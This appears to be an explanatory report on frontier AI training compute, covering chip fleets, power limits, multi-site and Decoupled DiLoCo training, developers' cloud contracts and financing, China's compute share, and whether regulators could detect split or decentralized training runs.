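The medians add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the total if 16 million were in service. The rest do other work, such as running open-weight models, generating video and recommending products.

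The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because the company disclosed the electric power of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which would supply about 1.5 million American homes. Power tripled each year, but computing roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The range for SpaceX is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres in Memphis.

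The range for Google DeepMind is the widest, from a fifth to half of Google's chips. Google owned nearly three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, but it is unclear which had more available for leading AI models.

### Why can't a firm use its whole fleet for one run?

Suppose Google used all 5 million H100-equivalents for a single run of 8.6 months, at 40% of their top speed:

$$5 \times 10^{6} \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 2.24 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

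That is about 90 times the estimate for Grok 4. But most of those chips already have work to do.

Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which runs customers' own programs as well as the versions of Gemini that it sells to companies. At the October 2026 rental price of an H100, 2.5 million H100-equivalents would rent for about $43 billion over 8.6 months. Google would lose that income and probably many of the customers.

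The other half has to supply both DeepMind and the recommendation systems that choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Much of Google's and Meta's income depends on these systems. Meta's are large neural networks with the same basic design as language models. Outside analysts estimated that recommendation took about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Meta has since put much more effort into leading AI models, so the share may be smaller now.

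OpenAI has no large cloud business or social network, but it has about a billion users. If it diverted the chips that serve them to training, ChatGPT would slow down or stop.

A firm's fleet also contains several generations of chips, spread across many places. In ordinary training, every machine waits for the slowest, so adding old chips to a run can waste some of the new chips' speed.

Still, a firm can train a leading model on part of its fleet. It can reserve new chips for a training run before any customer depends on them. OpenAI's computing grew by about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025, while a run like Grok 4's needs 100,000 of these for about 145 days.

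The world's supply of chips may become a tighter limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their computing was growing faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that if they have a 20% share and grow a third faster than the total, they will use about 40% of it after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can only grow about as fast as the industry produces chips.

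To keep quadrupling its computing each year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. So the companies' computing could grow more slowly from around 2030 even if investors stay patient, which would be the best chance for pooled training to catch up.

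### Electric power

The main reason to spread a training run over several sites is electricity. Large clusters now often have more than 100,000 AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes how power, cooling and space limit what one site can hold. John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some places could readily supply one gigawatt but five would "take some work".

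Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains why large supplies are so hard to get in the United States:

- A request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process.
- Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances.
- A utility that builds new lines and power stations for one customer could lose a lot of money if AI demand falls or the customer goes bankrupt.
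- A large AI cluster's demand can change by hundreds of megawatts, which makes the grid harder to keep stable.

Companies can generate power on site, as xAI did for its first Colossus data centre, but a gigawatt of generation may need its own large gas pipeline. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI said it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

Smaller amounts of power are easier to find, because utilities build the grid to meet a few hours of peak demand and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if the centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

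### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt cluster of 23 sites (the article's subtitle mentions a dozen) to find out whether one training run could use this scattered power. Each site is next to a gas power station in the eastern United States with between 300 and 800 megawatts to spare. The station with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable connects the sites.

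The cluster would have about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 30% of their top speed, they could perform 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI imagined using them to pre-train a model on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and use 4 trillion of them for each token.

Each site processes part of every batch, and all 23 exchange complete gradients before the next batch begins. The design doesn't use DiLoCo or compress any messages. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as training in a single data centre, so the distance between sites doesn't reduce the model's quality, though the time taken by the exchanges may slow training.

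The program cuts each gradient into 23 pieces and sends them round the ring in both directions. Each site adds its own numbers to a piece as it passes, and the completed totals then travel on to all the others. The timing works out as follows:

1. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, the cluster has to process each batch in about 4.8 seconds.
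3. A gradient of 72 trillion numbers at 16 bits each is about 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. A link of 6 petabits per second (6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) transfers that in about 0.19 seconds.
4. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so 4,800 kilometres add 0.024 seconds.

Each exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if every site stops calculating during each exchange, this adds less than 5% to the training time, or at most five days.

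A link of 6 petabits per second is 30 times as fast as MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

The batch size is the least certain number in the design. Larger batches give more accurate gradients, but beyond some size the extra accuracy hardly improves the model. Epoch AI extrapolated its limit of 1.1 billion tokens from experiments on much smaller runs, and DeepSeek used at most 63 million for V3. If the largest useful batch were only a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, each batch would take 1.2 seconds and the exchanges would add 18% to that time. Faster links could partly solve this. Most of the cost of fibre is burying it, so doubling the network's capacity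 would add only about $150 million.

Finding enough text would be harder, because the run needs about four times as many tokens as Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for the entire indexed Web. Epoch AI chose pure pre-training because it is the hardest kind of training to spread across data centres. In practice, it expects much of the computing to go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which need far less communication.

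The design also depends on private cables 600,000 times as fast as an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second business connection. A firm that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on cables avoids most of the problems that pooled projects try to solve with compression.

### Why firms will probably enlarge single sites first

Epoch AI concludes that the 10-gigawatt run is technically feasible, but that companies would prefer one large campus if they could get the power. More sites mean more links that can fail, more complicated software and separate permits in each state. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, and a future method might need constant, rapid communication that only a single site can provide.

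The article therefore predicts that firms will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and will prefer a network of sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts. Each site in such a network might have a capacity of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Some developers hope to build larger single sites. Crusoe, a data-centre company, says its planned 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts.

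SpaceX's Colossus 2 is the best guide to what one site can do now. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked it the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, not counting cooling. The 10-gigawatt design is about eight times as large when cooling is also excluded from its total.

SpaceX's 2026 target for Colossus 2 was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of its top speed, this hardware could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days. Over 8.6 months it could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 25 times as much as Grok 4's training required. A company with such a site can still train a model much larger than any publicly known one without connecting the site to another.

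### What have firms done across sites?

Google is the best-documented case. In September 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis described two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska, where Google's largest AI data centres were close together. Three of the Iowa and Nebraska sites are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Light in a fibre covers 50 miles in less than half a millisecond, so there is very little delay between these sites.

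Google trained Gemini 2.5, one of the leading models of 2025, in several data-centre buildings at once. It split each batch of training data between the buildings, as in Epoch AI's design. Epoch AI suspects, from the likely size of the run, that Google used two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on one campus. The run is therefore good evidence that a firm can train a leading model in several buildings, but not that it can do so across a continent.

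Nvidia tested training over a longer distance, running Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on about 1,500 chips in each of two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. Nvidia reports reaching over 96% of the speed it got from 3,072 chips in a single data centre. The test used a large model, but it measured only speed, and the cluster was small by the standards of leading developers.

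In its own write-up, the company Core Automation reported a run in November 2026 across sites about 9,000 miles apart. Light takes at least 0.14 seconds to travel that distance through fibre and back. When each batch takes several seconds, this delay slows the run only slightly, provided the link can also carry the data fast enough.

Microsoft has announced plans for a much larger system, a network of AI data centres in different regions that can work together on one training run. The network includes its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is due to have several gigawatts of power. Microsoft has stated this as the network's purpose, but the announcement is not evidence that it has trained a leading model this way.

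The same distinction applies to Virgo, a network design that Google introduced in 2026. Google intends it to make a whole campus of data centres work as a single system when one building lacks enough space or power. Cisco and Marvell are also developing equipment to link sites, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Training without waiting for every site

One broken chip can hold up all the others, even with faster cables. The original DiLoCo training method has the same problem, because every group of chips still has to take part in each exchange of updates.

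In April 2026, Google published a method called Decoupled DiLoCo, in which the groups don't wait for each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

1. Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and trains on its own text. After every step it reports how many steps and tokens it has completed, and it carries on without waiting for a reply.
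2. A central program, the syncer, treats the model as 24 parts and updates one of them at each step. Every part gets its turn once in 24 steps.
3. The syncer waits until a minimum number of groups have reported. In most of the experiments, the minimum was one. It then gives the others a short grace period, which it can fit in while the groups continue training.
4. It fetches the part from the groups that reported and calculates how far each one has moved it from the last shared version. It averages these changes, with more weight for groups that have done more work.
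5. It uses the average and a memory of earlier changes to update the shared version, then sends the result to the groups. Each group overwrites its own copy of that part and continues.

A group's weight depends on the tokens and steps it has completed since it last received that part:

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

Suppose one group has completed 24 steps of 1 million tokens each, a slower group has completed 12 steps of the same size, and a third group, which lost half its chips, has completed 24 steps of 500,000 tokens. Each group's weight is its total tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions. The weights are therefore 24 × 1 = 24, 12 × 1 = 12 and 12 × 0.5 = 6, so the groups contribute 57%, 29% and 14% of the average. The second and third groups have processed the same amount of text, but the second counts for twice as much because it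 calculated each step from a larger batch.

Averaging can also make the changes to the shared model too small. With billions of parameters, the changes from different groups point in almost completely different directions, so the average across eight groups is only about a third as large as any one group's change. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the sizes and directions of the changes separately, then combines the two. In a test with 16 groups and 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score from 52.7% to 54.5% on text tests and from 28.2% to 33.6% on image tests.

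If a chip breaks, only its own group has to stop or continue with fewer chips. After a short interruption, the group resumes with slightly outdated parameters, which the syncer gradually replaces. After a long interruption, the group copies the current model from a healthy group. It stores updates that arrive during the copying and applies them afterwards.

### How well does it work?

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method, gives three main comparisons with ordinary training:

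| Measure | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network speed needed between eight data centres | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Share of time spent on useful training, with frequent failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
| Average accuracy on tests | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |

The network speeds are those at which the chips spend 95% of their time calculating, for a model with 5 billion parameters and one second of calculation per step. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 gigabits per second, 236 times less than ordinary training, partly because it rounds each number in its updates to 4 bits. Without the rounding it needs 3.3 gigabits per second, 60 times less than ordinary training. Rounding to 4 bits seems nearly harmless, since it raised the error of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%. Rounding to 2 bits raised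 it by 32%.

The comparison of useful time is less fair. The 27% is for training that stops completely at every failure, but Google already has a method that lets ordinary training continue with fewer chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated both:

| Training method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
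| Ordinary, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 groups | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Compared with the better version of ordinary training, the gain at 1.2 million chips is from 58% to 88%. That would still be very valuable, because the same chips would do about 50% more useful work.

The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this rate aggressive. The interruptions that Meta reported while training Llama 3 come to roughly one per chip every five and a half years. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 210,000 do in the simulation. Ordinary training that continues with fewer chips would then do useful work 80% to 88% of the time, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups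 96% to 98% of the time. This advantage is much smaller than the one in the headline figures.

The accuracy figures come from 5-billion-parameter models that Google trained on a trillion tokens. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is too small to mean much. The average score on image tests varied by 0.9 points between ordinary runs that differed only in the number of simulated failures.

The results were more mixed after further training to follow instructions and solve problems. The model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 18.6% on a hard knowledge test, while the ordinary model scored 21.4%. On school mathematics, it scored 35.4% and the ordinary model 23.8%. Douillard, Rush and colleagues consider the models comparable overall. They found no consistent loss of quality in models with up to 9 billion parameters, but a leading model could be hundreds of times larger.

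Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using eight groups and links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the groups in one data centre. According to Douillard, it was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances.

The paper calls this last comparison "somewhat contrived". Nobody had reserved extra network capacity for the test, whereas a company planning a large conventional run would do so in advance, as in the 10-gigawatt design. The result is better evidence that Google could use spare chips wherever it has them, without first building special links.

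Those spare chips can be of different ages. In one test, Google combined two generations of TPUs, with the slowest group running 18% slower than the fastest, and then made the speeds vary further.

| Rule for each exchange | Useful time | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Wait for one group, no grace period | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one group, with a grace period | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

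Without the grace period, the syncer often updated the model from a single group's work, and the model became much worse. A short wait fixed this without leaving any chips idle.

This flexibility could ease the competition for chips inside a large firm, since training could use chips that customers may not need at night. To test the idea, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent groups of chips and added others in a simulated cycle of day and night. With twelve extra groups available for half of the work, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time, and ordinary training in 80%. With only one extra group, Decoupled DiLoCo saved 10%, while ordinary training took 7% longer than with no extra groups, because bringing in the distant chips added more time than they saved.

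## Can anyone outside the largest firms get enough computing?

A method that uses scattered spare chips mostly helps companies that own a lot of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed the two highest-ranked public models, rent nearly all their computing. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX own enormous numbers of chips but have not built a model as good.

### Renting from the owners

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since spread its orders widely. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, lists its commitments on 4 December 2026:

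| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion |
| Cerebras | $20 billion |

Many of these figures are upper limits, and the contracts mostly run for five to eight years. OpenAI also has an arrangement with Google, according to The Information. CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in renting out AI chips, gave OpenAI a sizeable stake under one of its contracts, Fortune reported.

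Rented machines are good enough to train a leading model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle is still completing, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI also leased a planned campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. If SB Energy finishes it, that 10-gigawatt campus will have as much power as all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design combined.

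Anthropic's prospectus gives more detail about its contracts. The table uses Tom's Hardware's account of the filing, except for the minimum for Google. That figure is higher and comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which used a later version of the filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
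| Google | At least $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |

Anthropic has to pay minimum amounts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the machines. By 10 November its purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with some payments due as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. In the previous version of the filing, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing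 and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the clearest case of a leading developer using computers that another company owns. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). That is $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Later deals raised the rent to about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing is delivered, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the first deal, so it was renting a large share of its chips to a direct competitor.

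### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue covers the computing it uses now. According to Sean, it had $17.0 billion in revenue and $9.9 billion in computing costs in the third quarter of 2026, although other costs left it with a small operating loss. But $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at that pace.

Investors supply the rest. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest ever, with 980 million shares sold at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies separately agreed to buy $26 billion of shares. Google and Nvidia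 committed to $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC to the remaining $6 billion.

Anthropic expected about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees. That would pay for about 110 training runs like Grok 4's at October's H100 rental price, but it is less than 12% of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Much of the $26 billion will go back to the companies that invested it, because they sell Anthropic its chips and cloud computing.

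Lenders also help finance Anthropic's computing. In some deals, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

All this depends on guesses about demand several years ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that misjudging the growth rate by a year could bankrupt the company. OpenAI may be facing a milder version of the problem. In early December its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20% below its internal plan. It had over $730 billion in commitments. When the shortfall became public, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% in a day and CoreWeave's fell 12.2%.

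A newcomer therefore needs investors willing to commit tens of billions of dollars, even if it doesn't need its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted their early backers when leading training runs were much smaller. Pooled projects have raised very little by comparison. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the combined funding of the best-known start-ups in the field at about $145 million, roughly 1/700 of what Anthropic expected to raise from its November share sales.

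### Renting from a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build or sell models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also control much of Anthropic's access to customers, because many businesses buy Claude through their cloud accounts with these companies. Such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first six months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud companies take a fee, can see Anthropic's prices and could steer customers towards their own models.

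Their investments give them limited power. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, which mainly gives its business partners nonvoting shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the directors.

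Cutting off a tenant this large would also hurt the owner. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the unfilled orders Amazon's cloud business had in September. OpenAI's contract could account for as much as 45% of Oracle's.

The SpaceX contract is less secure, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. PitchBook (2026) estimated, before the later deals enlarged the contract, that an emergency move would cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $5 billion. Anthropic could easily afford that, with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Finding enough replacement chips in three months would be harder. In the third quarter, when customers wanted more computing than its long-term contracts could supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices.

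A data centre owner's strongest leverage over a tenant is probably the timing of new capacity. If a centre opens late, the tenant can sometimes cancel the contract, but it still doesn't have the chips. A developer that wants to be first could lose more from a six-month delay than from any fee.

Tenants protect themselves by using several suppliers. Anthropic spent years on software that divides its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing. So far, depending on competitors hasn't stopped either tenant from having a higher-ranked public model than Google, which owns more AI computing than anyone else.

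### Building a site, as xAI did

An outsider can also build its own data centres if it has enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company opened Colossus 1 in Memphis the next year. By the end of 2025, Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, spent $12.7 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*.

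So a new company can build computing on the leaders' scale in about two years. That was enough to train Grok 4, in the largest training run publicly known, but not to keep xAI at the top. Musk is also an unusual outsider, because he was already the richest person in the world and few founders could raise that much money before they had a product.

### Public research computers

Governments own large computers that university researchers can use for free. Two of Europe's largest computers for AI opened in 2025. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448. For AI training, each chip is about as fast as an H100.

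If it did nothing else, JUPITER would need about 20 months to repeat Grok 4's training run, and Isambard-AI would need over seven years. In 8.6 months, about the longest sensible run, JUPITER could perform roughly 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times what was used to train GPT-4. The hardware is therefore good enough to train a strong model, though one well behind the leaders.

In practice no research group gets the whole machine for that long. Public supercomputers serve hundreds of projects, including climate and materials research, and committees usually award time in much smaller amounts. A government could reserve one for a single model. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, enough to match Grok 4's training run in five months. By the end of 2025, however, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million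 H100s.

### Starting from someone else's model

The cheapest way to get a very good model is to start with one that somebody else trained. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and continue the training, which is how INTELLECT-2 began. A group that downloads DeepSeek's V3 gets a model already trained with 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about seven times as much as was used to train Covenant-72B.

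A developer can distill a stronger model even if that model's parameters are secret. The developer sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, the teacher, and collects its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, as in pre-training.

This saves computing because the student no longer has to find good solutions by trial and error. Suppose the student solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, it has to generate about 100 million tokens for each success it can learn from. A teacher that can solve the problem supplies a correct solution in 10,000 tokens.

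When DeepSeek released R1, it compared reinforcement learning with training on a stronger model's output. It started with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. One copy went through over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek trained another copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and it solved 72.6%. The second copy did better with far less computing, but only because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

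A student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so distillation alone will not produce the first model with a new ability. Further reinforcement learning can take the student past its teacher, especially in subjects where a program can check the answers, but the group then needs its own computing and methods again.

Open-weight models can be close behind the leading closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by subject, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so their actual lead is longer.

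A small group that started from Kimi might draw level with the leaders on paper if its training method doubled the value of its computing. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the leaders' effective training compute grows about 15-fold a year. That is roughly a doubling every three months, so such a method would make up for a three-month lag. But the leaders would advance while the group was training, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, which has far more computing than most groups, would be better placed to try.

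### China's share of the computing

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models with surprisingly little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. This was slightly less than Anthropic alone was using. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of this computing, at least by rated speed, because new US export controls had interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

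Chips obtained in breach of export controls would add to the total, but Epoch AI doubts that there are the millions needed to close the gap. The figure also excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is a serious omission because overseas data centres let them use Nvidia chips without importing any.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this kind of renting by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. It is too early to see any effect. If Moonshot is right, the rule will also slow groups elsewhere, including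 American ones, that build on its models.

Distillation is the other disputed explanation for China's position. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of training on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. One American official told Reuters that this was the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts are consistent with China following closely, but neither explains how it would take the lead with 5% of the computing.

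Better methods for training over slow links don't remove that disadvantage. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but doesn't reduce how many a developer needs. So they expect export controls to remain relevant, and suggest that regulators could focus them more on memory speed and on the networking equipment inside servers.

### Could a large run go unnoticed?

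Some laws use training compute to determine which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. GPT-4 is over the European threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 4 is over both. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the compute set by the European threshold.

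A threshold works only if someone reports the total or an outsider can estimate it. One way to estimate it is for cloud providers to verify who is renting and notice when a customer uses enough chips for a very large run. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed such checks for the foreign customers of American clouds. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on the checks was moving too slowly. The November 2026 rule gives data-centre operators another reason to check their customers, since an operator that doesn't know who they are can't tell whether it needs a licence.

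Kryś and colleagues worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a modest customer. The total computing used doesn't change, so the legal duty stays the same, but the run becomes harder for anyone else to discover. Constant heavy traffic between the sites would reveal ordinary training, but low-communication methods produce much less of it. In the INTELLECT-1 run, the machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Providers could still detect a divided run by comparing the volume and destinations of their customers' traffic, but they would have to share that information with each other.

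Training on many owners' machines also complicates both kinds of oversight. If contributors use their own hardware, there are no cloud customers for a provider to check. If dozens of participants each do 1% or 2% of the work, it may be unclear who must add up the total and report it. Kryś and colleagues add that a network with no central operator would have no obvious off-switch. No such network exists yet. Covenant AI and Pluralis each organised their own runs and could have answered a regulator's questions.

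An open run is also hard to keep secret, because it has to recruit strangers. Even if no quality were lost, reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 8.6 months would take about 6,000 machines like the mid-range ones in Pluralis's network, around 80 times as many as it had running at once. A government would probably know about the run but have trouble finding someone to hold responsible.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing, think these fears are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing to train a leading model, even if they spread it over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent on a large scale. Secret construction is also unlikely, because the data centres would still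 be large and laying the fibre between them would be visible.

This argument is convincing for leading systems. A training run like Grok 4's, split evenly among ten providers, would still need 10,000 H100s from each for almost five months. Each provider would receive about $20 million a month, so it would know the customer well.

According to Transformer's article, reinforcement learning could weaken the argument because it needs fewer exchanges between chips, so developers could do more of it in smaller buildings without special cables. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, cautioned that nobody understood the new approach well enough to be sure. INTELLECT-2 has since spread part of its reinforcement learning over the Internet, but it still relied on a model that somebody else had pre-trained.

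Smaller runs are the more realistic concern. About 11,000 H100s can reach California's threshold in 8.6 months, which would cost around $190 million at October's rental price. If the work were divided among several providers, each order would be fairly ordinary. If better methods continue to cut the computing needed for a given result threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Regulators could then see every leading run and still miss someone training a model as capable as the leading ones of two years earlier.
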